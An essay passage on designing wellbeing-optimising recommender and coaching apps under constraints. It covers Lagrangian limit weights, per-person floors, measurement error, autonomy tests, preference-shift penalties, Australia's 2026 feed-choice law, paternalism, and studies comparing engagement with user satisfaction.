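The weight on enjoyment rises while enjoyment is below its minimum and falls while it is above. Suppose the coaching app starts with the weight on every limit at zero and updates the weights monthly with a step size of 0.01. It puts everyone on the strict programme, where enjoyment is two points too low, so the weight on enjoyment rises by 0.02 a month. After three months the weight reaches 0.06 and the app moves everyone to the tailored programme. That programme breaks the limit on inequality, so the weight on inequality rises until the app switches to another programme.

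Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such a system meets its limits in the long run and comes close to the best attainable result, with a shortfall that shrinks as the step size does. They assume that some policy meets every limit with room to spare and that the measurements are unbiased. The guarantee covers the sequence of policies as a whole, so if the company stopped adjusting the weights on the limits, users would be left with whichever programme was running, which could be the strict one. Being moved between programmes for years may be acceptable for a robot, but a person might find it exhausting.

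### Averages can hide the people below the floor

The 40/40/20 mix passes every test, although the strict programme, which a fifth of users follow, falls below the floors for both enjoyment and control. If the company applies the two floors to each person, it has to drop the strict programme before it optimises anything. This makes the floors closer to side constraints in Nozick's sense. The limit on the gap still applies to the whole group. The best remaining choice is half light and half tailored, which raises average wellbeing by 0.15 SD, 0.03 SD less than the 40/40/20 mix.

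The company might try to avoid this loss by rotating everyone through the programmes, with one strict week in every five. Each user's average for the year would then be 6 for enjoyment and 0.78 for control, so a floor on each person's yearly average would permit the rotation. But everybody would spend about ten weeks of the year below both floors. A limit therefore has to specify the period it applies to as well as the people it covers. *SOBA* (2020) sets a fairly fine-grained limit for a recommender that tries to reduce the load on a network. The average quality of the recommender's suggestions must stay above a floor for every item a user might be viewing, so good suggestions after one video cannot make up for bad ones after another.

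Some limits are easier to apply as a budget for each person. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a driver who wants the most pleasant route across the country without spending more than a fixed amount on tolls. The software records the remaining budget as part of the driver's state, so it can choose differently when money is short. A coaching app could likewise track how many times it has locked each user's phone that month and stop after three, even if it predicts that another lock would greatly benefit the user.

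Designers also have to decide how severely to penalise a system for exceeding its budget during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts an earlier method, which imposes an infinite penalty as soon as the budget runs out, with its own bounded one. The infinite penalty is meant to keep practically every run within the limit. The bounded penalty makes it easier to prove how far the system can fall short while it is learning. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that a finite penalty above a certain size guarantees that any optimal policy meets the limit on average. Phone locks are easy to count, so the company could instead program the app to refuse a fourth.

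The lottery may also be hard to justify to users. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, observes that randomised policies can be much better than fixed ones but are often hard to justify to the people they affect. A user who asks why the app locks her phone and not her sister's would not be satisfied to hear that the lottery keeps average enjoyment at exactly 6. Letting people choose their own programme would be easier to justify, but the company could no longer control the mix.

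### When the measurements are wrong

So far we have assumed that the company knows the true effect of every programme. Suppose instead that the strict programme has no benefit but appears to have one, perhaps because unhappy users stopped answering the survey.

| Rule | Light / tailored / strict | Measured gain | True gain if strict does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.30 | 0 |
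| Limits on averages | 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Enjoyment and control floors for each person | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Without limits, the company would put everyone on a programme that does nothing for them, and limits reduce this to a fifth of users. Limits can therefore reduce the effect of a measurement error as well as protect the things they measure. Such an error also changes the case for per-person floors, which give a better result than limits on averages whenever the strict programme's true benefit is below 0.15, half its measured value.

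How well limits protect against an error in the wellbeing measure depends on which programme the measure overrates. If the tailored programme were the worthless one, the company would gain 0.30 without limits and only 0.10 with limits on averages. Limits reduce the effect of an error when they restrict the overrated policies, but they don't replace checking whether the measure is right.

The company can also be wrong about whether it meets a limit. Suppose ratings of enjoyment have a standard deviation of 2 points and 400 people answer, so the standard error of the average is 0.1. If the estimate is exactly at the floor of 6, the true average is about as likely to be below the floor as above it. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, the company should require an estimate of at least 6.16. At the shadow price of 0.06 per point, this margin of 0.16 points lowers wellbeing by about 0.01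 SD. Collecting 2,500 answers would cut both the margin and the loss of wellbeing by more than half.

### Blocking a release

A company can test a change on a small group of users before launching it, and block the change if it breaks a limit. Wu and colleagues describe a system at YouTube that does much of what this requires. YouTube trains each experimental ranking model on about 1% of its traffic, checks the model's quality on stored data before using it, and compares it with the current version in live experiments that last about a week.

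The result of such a test depends on whether the company must show that a change is harmful or that it is safe. Suppose a change would lower average enjoyment to 5.9, just below the floor of 6, and the company collects 400 answers. If it blocks only changes that score clearly below 6, at the usual 5% level, it will approve this change about three times in four. If it approves only changes that score clearly above 6, it will approve this change less than 1% of the time, but it will also block a harmless change with a true score of 6.2 about a third of the time. With 2,500 answers, it would almost never block the harmless change. A company that takes its limits seriously should use the stricter rule and collect the larger sample. It should also test against the fixed floor rather than the previous version, because ten successive drops of 0.05, each too small to notice, add up to half a point.

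The limit on inequality takes much more data to test. To estimate the gap in gains, the company has to compare treated and untreated users among both the healthy and the chronically ill. Even if it could recruit equal numbers of healthy and chronically ill users, it would need about 40,000 answers to estimate the gap to within 0.04 SD. With 5,000 answers, it could estimate the gap only to within about 0.11 SD, so it could not tell whether the gap exceeded 0.06 SD. A week's test also cannot detect effects on wellbeing that take months to appear, so after launch the company would need to keep some users on the old version for comparison and be ready to reverse the change.

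### When no policy meets every limit

A set of limits may be impossible to satisfy. If the coaching company demanded enjoyment of 7.5, none of its programmes would qualify. Other conflicts are harder to see. Suppose its managers keep the original limits and also require a gain of at least 0.20. Each requirement is achievable on its own, but the prices found earlier prove that no mix within the limits can gain more than 0.18, so the requirements cannot all be met together. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that prices can often provide such a proof, which spares the company a search for a policy that does not exist.

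When software adjusts its own penalties for breaking limits, a penalty that keeps rising and never settles is a warning that the limits may be impossible to meet together. Fixed weights would give no such warning, because a weighted formula always ranks some option highest, even if that option breaks every limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that checking whether a solution exists is fairly straightforward if the company allows policies to randomise, at least with a common discount factor and well-behaved numbers. If policies may not randomise, the check belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

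The company should decide in advance what to do if no option meets every limit. It could rank its limits and relax the least important one first, or go back to the last version that passed. For a single suggestion, the simplest fallback is to make none.

### A simulated test with real trade-offs

Uğurel and Yabe used that fallback in their simulation of recommendations for outings. The simulation covered 60 days and had 250 artificial travellers in a grid-shaped city. They trained the recommenders on the first 59 days, compared them on the last, and averaged the results over five runs. They tested the two rules described earlier, which set a minimum chance, α, of leaving the traveller no worse off and a cap on expected regret. In the table, utility is the value of an outing minus the cost of travel, and a higher Gini coefficient means that utility was spread more unequally across trips.

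| Recommender | Mean utility | Suggestions withheld | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 100% | 0.159 |
| Standard | 0.089 | 33% | 0.151 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.214 | 56% | 0.155 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 62% | 0.144 |
| Cap on regret | 0.242 | 45% | 0.142 |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 41% | 0.159 |

Both rules more than doubled the average utility of the standard recommender, largely by making recommendations less often. The paper claims that they close roughly two-thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and the one with perfect knowledge, but its own figures imply about half. Under both rules, fewer travellers ended up worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. The share was 31% under the cap on regret, compared with 40% under the standard recommender, which is a reduction of about a fifth, not the 30% the paper reports.

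Inequality fell only slightly, with the Gini coefficient dropping from 0.151 to 0.142 at best, and neither rule limited it. The recommender with perfect knowledge produced the highest average utility but no more equality than having no recommender. Tightening the limits by raising α above 0.6 reduced utility, and at 0.9 the system withheld every suggestion, so travellers were no better off than without it.

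The ranking of the recommenders stayed the same in 34 of 35 checks with different settings, so it doesn't depend on one lucky choice of numbers. But the travellers' enjoyment follows the same basic formula that the rules use to predict it, so the simulation can show only that the rules work if people are roughly as the model describes. It can't test whether the formula correctly describes what makes an evening worthwhile, or whether real users would welcome a recommender that makes no suggestion half the time. The authors acknowledge that they have not validated their travellers against data on individual people.

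The problem is more serious when a simulation also infers how people feel from how much they use the product. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users of a video feed that changes its policy when negative emotions persist, and reported better emotional recovery with little loss of engagement. They labelled frequent interaction and steady viewing as happiness, and a sharp drop in use as stress. Someone who put her phone away to spend the weekend with friends would therefore be counted as stressed and needing the feed's help to recover.

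## What should a limit on autonomy protect?

The control scores of the three coaching programmes, from 0.5 to 0.9, were made up. A real company would have to decide what such a score measures before setting a minimum. Respecting users' autonomy could mean giving them control over the product, influencing them only in ways they would approve of, or not manipulating them. A product can do one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

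### Control

A user has control if she can see what the product is doing, change it, refuse its suggestions and leave. To test this, a company might ask 500 users of a feed to stop dieting videos from appearing, then record how many find the right setting and whether the videos are still gone a month later. For a coaching app, testers could refuse every suggestion for a week and check whether the app sends more reminders.

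The second half of the feed test matters because a button may have little effect. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data from volunteers to study YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Pressing "Dislike" prevented only about 12% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

Control is the easiest of the three to check, and a company can guarantee it to every user. But testing the settings doesn't show how the product affects people who never open them.

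### Endorsement

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it, which he called a second-order desire. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is glad of it. Frankfurt held that the unwilling addict does not act of his own free will. Someone who scrolls until one in the morning and wishes she didn't want to is in a milder version of his position. On this view, an influence respects her autonomy if it helps her act on the desires she wants to act on.

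Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, offers a way to measure something similar. It treats autonomy as acting willingly, for reasons one accepts as one's own. A patient who follows a doctor's advice because she sees the point of it is acting autonomously. Researchers ask people to rate different reasons for doing something and often combine the ratings into an index:

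index = 2 × enjoyment + personal value − guilt − 2 × outside pressure

Suppose a user of a coaching app rates her reasons for taking the walks it recommends from 1 to 7. She gives 2 to enjoying them, 3 to valuing them, 5 to feeling guilty if she skips them and 6 to wanting the reminders to stop. Her index is −10, on a scale from −18 to 18. She may have full control over the app and still be walking mainly to stop the reminders.

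Endorsement is harder to trust than control because the product can create it. Someone whose feed has led her to love celebrity quarrels may sincerely approve of being shown them. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin therefore required that the reflection behind an endorsement be free of manipulation. A company could approximate this by describing the intended influence to people before they start, asking whether they approve, asking again after six months, and counting only those who approve both times. It would also have to survey people who stopped using the product.

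### Non-manipulation

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. An app that tells its user a walk will probably help her sleep gives her a reason to consider, whereas a false countdown to the end of a "walking streak" relies on her not thinking. Under this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree, and people can disagree about whether cheerful music or a photograph of a sad dog engages reflection "sufficiently".

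One possible test is to tell a random half of users which technique the app is using. Suppose 20% of users go for a walk without a prompt, and 32% go when the app tells them that most of their neighbours have already been out. If only 21% go when the app also says it chose this message because it makes people feel left behind, the message probably worked because users didn't scrutinise it. Detecting the difference between 32% and 21% would take about 250 people in each group, far fewer than a test of wellbeing needs.

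An influence may bypass people's deliberation even if it still works after they are told about it. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues told people filling in end-of-life care directives that the form had a pre-selected option meant to steer them. The default still influenced their choices. People can know about a default and keep it because changing it takes effort.

### Where the tests disagree

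| Design | Control | Endorsement | Non-manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feed with excellent settings whose default ranking plays on envy | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A phone lock that a user sets in the morning and cannot undo that night | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| An app that exaggerates how late it is, because its user asked it to | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| An employer's app that openly requires a daily walk | Fail | Fail | Pass |

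The phone lock fails the test of control only if control means being able to change one's mind at any moment. The exaggerated clock is strange because the user has arranged her own deception, and many people would see nothing wrong with it. An autonomy limit that banned everything that fails even one test would ban both.

The three readings also suit different kinds of limit. A company can make control a rule for every user, and it can forbid particular manipulative techniques, which comes closest to Nozick's side constraint. It can measure endorsement only through surveys, so a limit on endorsement has to be a number, such as the share of users who approve. If the company used only a single average autonomy score, good settings could offset a manipulative default.

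### Penalising changes in what people want

None of these tests deals well with slow influence. A feed might gradually change what its users care about without ever deceiving anyone. Software that plans months ahead could even do better by making users' tastes more predictable, because predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. Micah Carroll and colleagues propose a way to limit such changes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

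The company first uses records of past behaviour to train a model of how people's preferences respond to what they see. This requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce clicks. The company then simulates a new recommender and predicts how users' preferences would develop under it. It compares these with "safe" preferences, such as the ones users started with or the ones they would develop under random recommendations. Finally it trains the recommender with a penalty for moving people away from the safe course. In simplified form,

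penalised score = benefit − ν × |predicted preference − baseline preference|

where ν sets how much the company cares about the shift. The paper's own measure is subtler: it judges the items people end up choosing by how much they would have liked them with their baseline preferences.

Suppose a user's taste for celebrity quarrels, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.35 in six months without the feed's influence. One ranking would keep her on the feed for 50 minutes a day and raise her taste to 0.80. Another would keep her for 44 minutes and raise it to 0.40. With ν at 20, the penalty is 20 times the distance from 0.35, so the first ranking scores 50 − 9 = 41 and the second 44 − 1 = 43. The penalty therefore changes the choice from the first ranking to the second. A wellbeing product would use its wellbeing score instead of minutes.

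In simulations, where the true preferences are known, Carroll and colleagues found that recommenders with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe course. Estimates of how the systems would perform also correlated strongly with the true results and ranked the systems in the same order. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model's success in predicting behaviour can give some confidence in it. But a person may click out of liking, habit or boredom, and models based on different motives could predict the same clicks.

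Choosing the baseline is a more basic difficulty. Starting preferences can be measured at least partly, but holding people to them would keep a 14-year-old's tastes the same until he was 20. Random recommendations are an odd standard for how someone would "naturally" develop, because a random feed also influences people, and nobody would choose to live with one. Life without the product might be a better comparison, but people who leave one app mostly move to others. There may be no uninfluenced version of a person to use as a baseline.

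The formula also penalises welcome and unwelcome changes equally. If a coaching app raises someone's liking for running from 0.10 to 0.55, the penalty is the same as for the user whose taste for quarrels rose from 0.35 to 0.80. Yet learning to enjoy exercise, jazz or the company of neighbours often improves people's lives, and is sometimes why they use the product.

Later work has not removed the problem. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022) proposed training a system as though users' preferences would follow a fixed course whatever it did. This removes the system's incentive to change those preferences, but it may still change them by accident, and someone must specify the course. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and other colleagues compared eight ways to define what a system should aim for when its users' preferences can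 change. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to allow useful change.

A company could make the penalty more sensible by asking users which changes they want. If someone joins a coaching app to learn to like running, the company would remove the penalty for that change but keep it for changes in her taste for gossip or gambling. People cannot foresee every change they would welcome, so the company would have to ask again periodically, and by then their answers might reflect the app's influence. With this change, the penalty can help detect unexpected shifts, but it depends too much on the baseline to serve as the autonomy limit by itself.

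### Do people use controls?

Only one or two percent of users adjust a control, but far more say they are interested in doing so. UA.News' *Australia proposes social media algorithm switch*, which relays a BBC report, cites a 2026 survey in which almost half of Australians were willing to turn off algorithmic recommendations, though about two-thirds of Generation Z would keep them. Head Topics' *Australia Mandates Social Media Opt-Out From Algorithms*, a condensed news summary, cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries in which one in five would turn them off, but it does not identify the survey.

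The gap has at least two explanations. People may say they want control because it sounds sensible, then find they are content without it. Or they may want it, but not enough to search through menus. A prompt that shows everyone both options would help to distinguish these explanations, because it removes most of the effort.

Giving users control can lower their wellbeing if they use it to give up a benefit. Suppose a coaching app's tailored programme raises wellbeing by an average of 0.20 SD, and a fifth of its users turn the tailoring off. If those users had been benefiting as much as everyone else, the average gain falls to 0.16 SD. But if the tailoring didn't suit them, they lose nothing by turning it off and may be better off. The company can't tell from the average alone which of these happened.

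Instagram has claimed a much larger effect. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, who runs the app, told Australian journalists that a chronological feed can cut engagement by as much as 50% and that satisfaction scores fall sharply. He said this was because companies, brands and publishers post so often that they crowd out everyone else. These are the company's own claims, and Mosseri made them while Australia was consulting on a law that Instagram had reason to oppose.

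The claim about engagement plausibly gets the direction of the effect right. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, and these users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Less time on Instagram is bad for the company, but not necessarily for the user. Constantin points out that the Australian legislators regard high engagement as the harm, so they wanted the drop that Mosseri warned them about. She takes the crowding problem more seriously, but adds that professional accounts learned to post so much because the ranked feed rewarded it.

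A sharp drop in satisfaction would matter more, since it would suggest that control conflicts with the other goals of the design. To interpret the figure, we would need to know whether Instagram assigned people to the chronological feed at random and how long it tracked them. People also chose the accounts they follow during years when the ranking hid most of what those accounts posted. Someone might dislike the new feed for a week, unfollow some shops, and then like it better. First reactions can also reverse, as they did in the YouTube and Facebook tests.

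### Australia's law on choosing a feed

Australia will soon provide better evidence. On 8 September 2026 the government published a draft law and a plan called "My Feed, My Way". Under the plan, platforms must notify new and existing users and let them either keep personalised recommendations in their default feed or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, described this as a choice for people over 16.

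Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to *Australia passes online safety law*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. A deal with the Greens raised the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. The conservative opposition calls the law a licence for censorship and has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election.

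After the vote, the new switch still depends on rules from the minister. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) allows the minister to require specified services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how a service's features work for them. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the law as passed lets the minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, and that the government is still consulting on those rules. The main duties begin after a 12-month transition. The draft counted this from Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, so on that timetable the duties cannot apply before late November 2027.

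How much control people get will depend on the details. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return to recommendations at the next visit. According to UA.News, the government wants the chosen feed to stay on when someone returns to the app, and to be at least as convenient as the personalised one. GeekRadar notes that opting out determines which accounts supply the posts, but not how the service orders them. A platform could therefore rank followed accounts' posts by predicted interest, which might avoid much of the crowding that Mosseri described. His 50% figure is for a chronological feed and may not apply to a ranked one.

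Of the three readings, the law protects only control, and only over one part of a product. An academic quoted by Scimex (2026), an Australian service that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, similarly says the change may give people control over the algorithm without giving them greater agency, because peers, social norms and their own habits also shape what happens online. Someone could opt out and still get a misleading notification every evening. An off switch is also of limited use to someone who wants a feed that serves her own goals. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, regards an off switch as a sensible start but favours open systems that separate the social network from the ranking, so that people could choose among rankings. One of those rankings could be built for wellbeing.

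### The case against overriding people for their own good

Even a product with good controls may act against what a user has chosen. Suppose a woman wants to stay up talking to her sister, who is about to move abroad, but her coaching app locks the phone at eleven because its model predicts that she will feel better if she sleeps. The app has put its prediction above her own judgement about how to spend the evening.

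The number does not deserve that standing, because it comes mostly from other people's answers and is a weak guide to any one person's. It also leaves out what she knows about her sister. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that when society interferes in their private affairs, it will usually do so in the wrong place.

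Better measurement would not justify the lock. Even if the app correctly predicts that she will be miserable the next day, she is entitled to spend her evening badly. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is insulting because one party substitutes its judgement for another's on a matter that is properly the other's to decide. A parent or doctor who does this must at least face the person and hear her reasons. Software can do it to millions of people at once, on behalf of a company that gains from their continued use. Worse, if she complains, the company can blame her complaint on the same tiredness or bias that the lock was meant to correct, so nothing she could say would count as evidence that the app was wrong.

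This argument is very strong against overriding a decision but weaker against ranking. A feed has to put something first, and if a user has expressed no view about the order, ranking by a wellbeing measure does not override a choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make this point about defaults in general, and call steering people while leaving every option open "libertarian paternalism". Since hardly anyone changes a default, though, the company should say what it is steering users towards and check that they endorse it.

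Defenders of stronger measures can appeal to soft paternalism, the view that others may interfere with a choice that isn't really voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, the decision is his. Similarly, an app could pause briefly and show a reminder before it carries out the user's choice.

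Few choices are perfectly informed and calm, so a company determined to interfere could always find a defect in one. Joel Feinberg, who developed soft paternalism most fully, required more evidence that a choice was voluntary when the possible harm was more serious and harder to reverse. By that standard, a company would need almost no such evidence before accepting a user's choice to stay up late.

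Restrictions can also be justified as self-binding, in which a user limits her own later choices. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to ignore his pleas. A user who sets her own phone lock, perhaps because she knows which temptations she gives in to, does much the same. The app then enforces her judgement instead of its designers'. But her later wish to unlock the phone is also her own, and she may have learned something since she set the lock. A reasonable lock would therefore be short, with an exit for emergencies, and any change to the settings could take effect the next day.

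Consent might justify a wider power, such as permission for the app to intervene whenever it predicts a benefit, since people already hand over some decisions to others, such as personal trainers. Ticking a box beneath forty pages of terms would not be enough. The company would have to explain which choices the app may block, let people refuse without losing the rest of the service, and let them withdraw consent later. Even then, few users could predict what such an open-ended power would allow, so it is safer to ask for permission one feature at a time.

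### Adults, children and people in crisis

For a competent adult, these replies justify reminders, honest defaults and locks she sets herself, but not locks the app imposes. The retired violinist's app may tell her that late rehearsals are bad for her blood pressure, but if she keeps playing in the quartet, it should help her fit her sleep around the rehearsals.

Children's choices carry less authority than adults' choices, and parents override them daily. Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should protect the options the child will want once old enough to choose. This supports limiting features that might fix children's habits early, while giving children more say as they grow. It also counts against a wellbeing feed that steers every 12-year-old towards whatever currently makes 12-year-olds content.

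Australia's law is meant to shield under-18s from material that encourages eating disorders and from design features with "negative behavioural impacts". Under the September draft, endless feeds, displays of likes and recommender features all counted as having such impacts, whatever the recommender was optimised for. A feed that maximised wellbeing would apparently fall into the same category as one that maximised clicks. The plan also gives people over 16 a choice of feed, so a 17-year-old would be trusted to choose her feed while being protected from some of the options.

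The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids* reports that Wells defended the bill by comparing it to seat belts, which governments kept even though people disliked them. But seat belts prevent a grave harm and barely burden the wearer, while the measured effects of social media on wellbeing are small and uncertain, and a teenager who loses the feed may also lose friendships. Adults must wear seat belts too, so the comparison proves little about children in particular. Protection can also fail in practice. The same report cites data from a parental control company showing that under-16s in Australia were using apps such as Instagram and TikTok more, even though the country bans them from having accounts.

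People in crisis have the strongest claim to be protected from their own choices, because despair or an eating disorder can impair the judgement that respect for autonomy depends on. Some people with bipolar disorder sign advance directives when well, asking for treatment during a later episode even if they then refuse it. A coaching app could offer a modest version by letting users name a friend for it to contact if their answers suggest they are becoming ill.

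Without such instructions, the app has to guess who is in crisis. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 users are in crisis, and a detector identifies 800 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other users. Only about one in seven of the 5,750 people it flags is in crisis. Offering all of them a helpline number does little harm. Locking their phones or alerting their families would override the choices of nearly 5,000 people who were not in crisis.

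This helps when a user searches for dieting videos and the recommender's data suggest she may have an eating disorder. The company doesn't wrong her by removing such videos from her feed, because she has no claim to be shown them unprompted, and it can do this on fairly weak evidence. Refusing her search is different because she has made a choice. If she is an adult, the app could show information about getting help, then the ordinary results, without the material promoting starvation that it excludes for every user. If she is 13, it could refuse the search and tell her why.

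## What does a minimum level of pleasure add?

A product can leave every choice to its users and still be unpleasant to use. The limit on pleasure, P(π) ≥ p, rules out policies under which people don't enjoy using the product enough. The case for this limit depends on whether enjoyment benefits people or helps the company meet its other goals.

### Reasons for a floor

Pleasure is good in itself according to hedonism and most objective-list theories, so a minimum level is useful when what the product optimises for leaves pleasure out. A coaching app that scores only blood pressure and sleep has no basis for recommending a walk with friends over the same number of minutes on a treadmill. It may even recommend the treadmill, which is easier to schedule and record.

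People also abandon products they dislike. Suppose a strict exercise programme raises wellbeing by 0.30 SD among people who stick to it, but 60% give up in the first month and gain nothing. A more enjoyable programme raises wellbeing by only 0.20 SD, but just 10% give up. Averaged over everyone who started, the gains are 0.12 and 0.18 SD, so a company that counts the people who left will choose the enjoyable programme even without a minimum level of pleasure. But measuring those gains may take six months, and by then most users of the strict programme will have left. Users can rate their enjoyment within days, so a minimum level of pleasure can give the company an early warning.

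### Enjoyment, satisfaction and engagement

Satisfaction is how people judge an experience afterwards. It can differ both from how much they enjoyed the experience at the time and from how much they engaged with it. Suppose a user opens her feed on three evenings and gives ratings out of ten:

| What the feed shows | Minutes of use | Enjoyment during use | Satisfaction next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
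| An argument about a local road scheme | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| Comedy clips | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| A friend's account of her father's death | 12 | 4 | 9 |

Software that maximised the minutes she spent on it would show her more arguments. If it maximised her enjoyment, it would show her comedy, and if it maximised her satisfaction, it would show her the friend's post.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on Twitter between engagement and what people say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like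 each one.

Readers rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher overall, and rated the political ones 0.18 SD lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. The engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 SD and happier by 0.12 SD. A company that asked only about happiness would have concluded that the ranking made its feed more enjoyable.

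Milli and colleagues also reordered about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the ten highest-rated tweets made readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Fewer of these tweets came from the reader's political opponents, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. This part of the study was exploratory, and Twitter's algorithm had already selected about half the tweets for engagement. Participants rated tweets one at a time in a survey, so the results are better evidence of what they wanted to see than of how much they would enjoy an evening on the reordered feed.

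Some kinds of engagement reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values X's ranking promoted. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies hardly matched them and, among Democrats, slightly opposed them. People often reply to disagree, and according to X's 2023 documentation, the ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This might explain the mismatch between the ranking and users' values, but Epstein and colleagues did not test the explanation experimentally, and their data on individual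 engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the ranking slightly favoured Republicans' values.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps when a guest finishes it. The host can't tell from watching the guest eat whether the guest loves crisps or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

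Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her. Each post she wants is worth v on average, and every post costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. For a visit to the feed,

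expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected number of posts = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the posts she wants and the part with p covers those she sees after she has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed at all, and does so only if the expected benefit is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the results are:

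| Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.91 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, visits nearly triple in length while their benefit almost disappears. At 0.96, a visit would leave her worse off than not visiting, so she quits. A company that measured only time spent would see steady improvement until she deleted her account.

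Better content can produce the same early pattern. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 because the posts hold her real interest for longer, visits also double to 20 posts, but their benefit doubles to 40. Removing temptation is not always best, either. If more tempting posts are also better, so that v is 3 + p, her benefit peaks at about 25 when p is 0.68.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants, so it gives no value to any fun she has after she meant to stop. A hedonist would object to this. A minimum level of enjoyment partly answers the objection, because it depends on how the whole visit felt. For the same reason, it is a poor way to detect overuse, since someone can enjoy all ten extra posts and still wish she had gone to bed.

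Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to detect overuse. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. It shouldn't simply minimise the difference between intended and actual use, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

Later researchers have looked for signs of lasting value in users' behaviour. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024) modelled when users return to a platform to infer whether its recommendations match their considered preferences. The preprint of the Twitter study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), calls this a "System 2" recommender, after a common name for slow, deliberate thinking. It fits the two-selves model,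 in which the reflective self decides whether to come back. Uğurel and Yabe cite another formal model, in which a recommender can exploit temptation by steering people towards options that engage them but leave them unsatisfied. Return visits are a better signal than time spent if people return deliberately, but many people open an app out of habit.

### How much use do people not want?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured both habit and temptation in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app on the participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

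To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes (39%) less a day than the control group. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes less a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes less in the next three, because using them less had made it easier to keep doing so.

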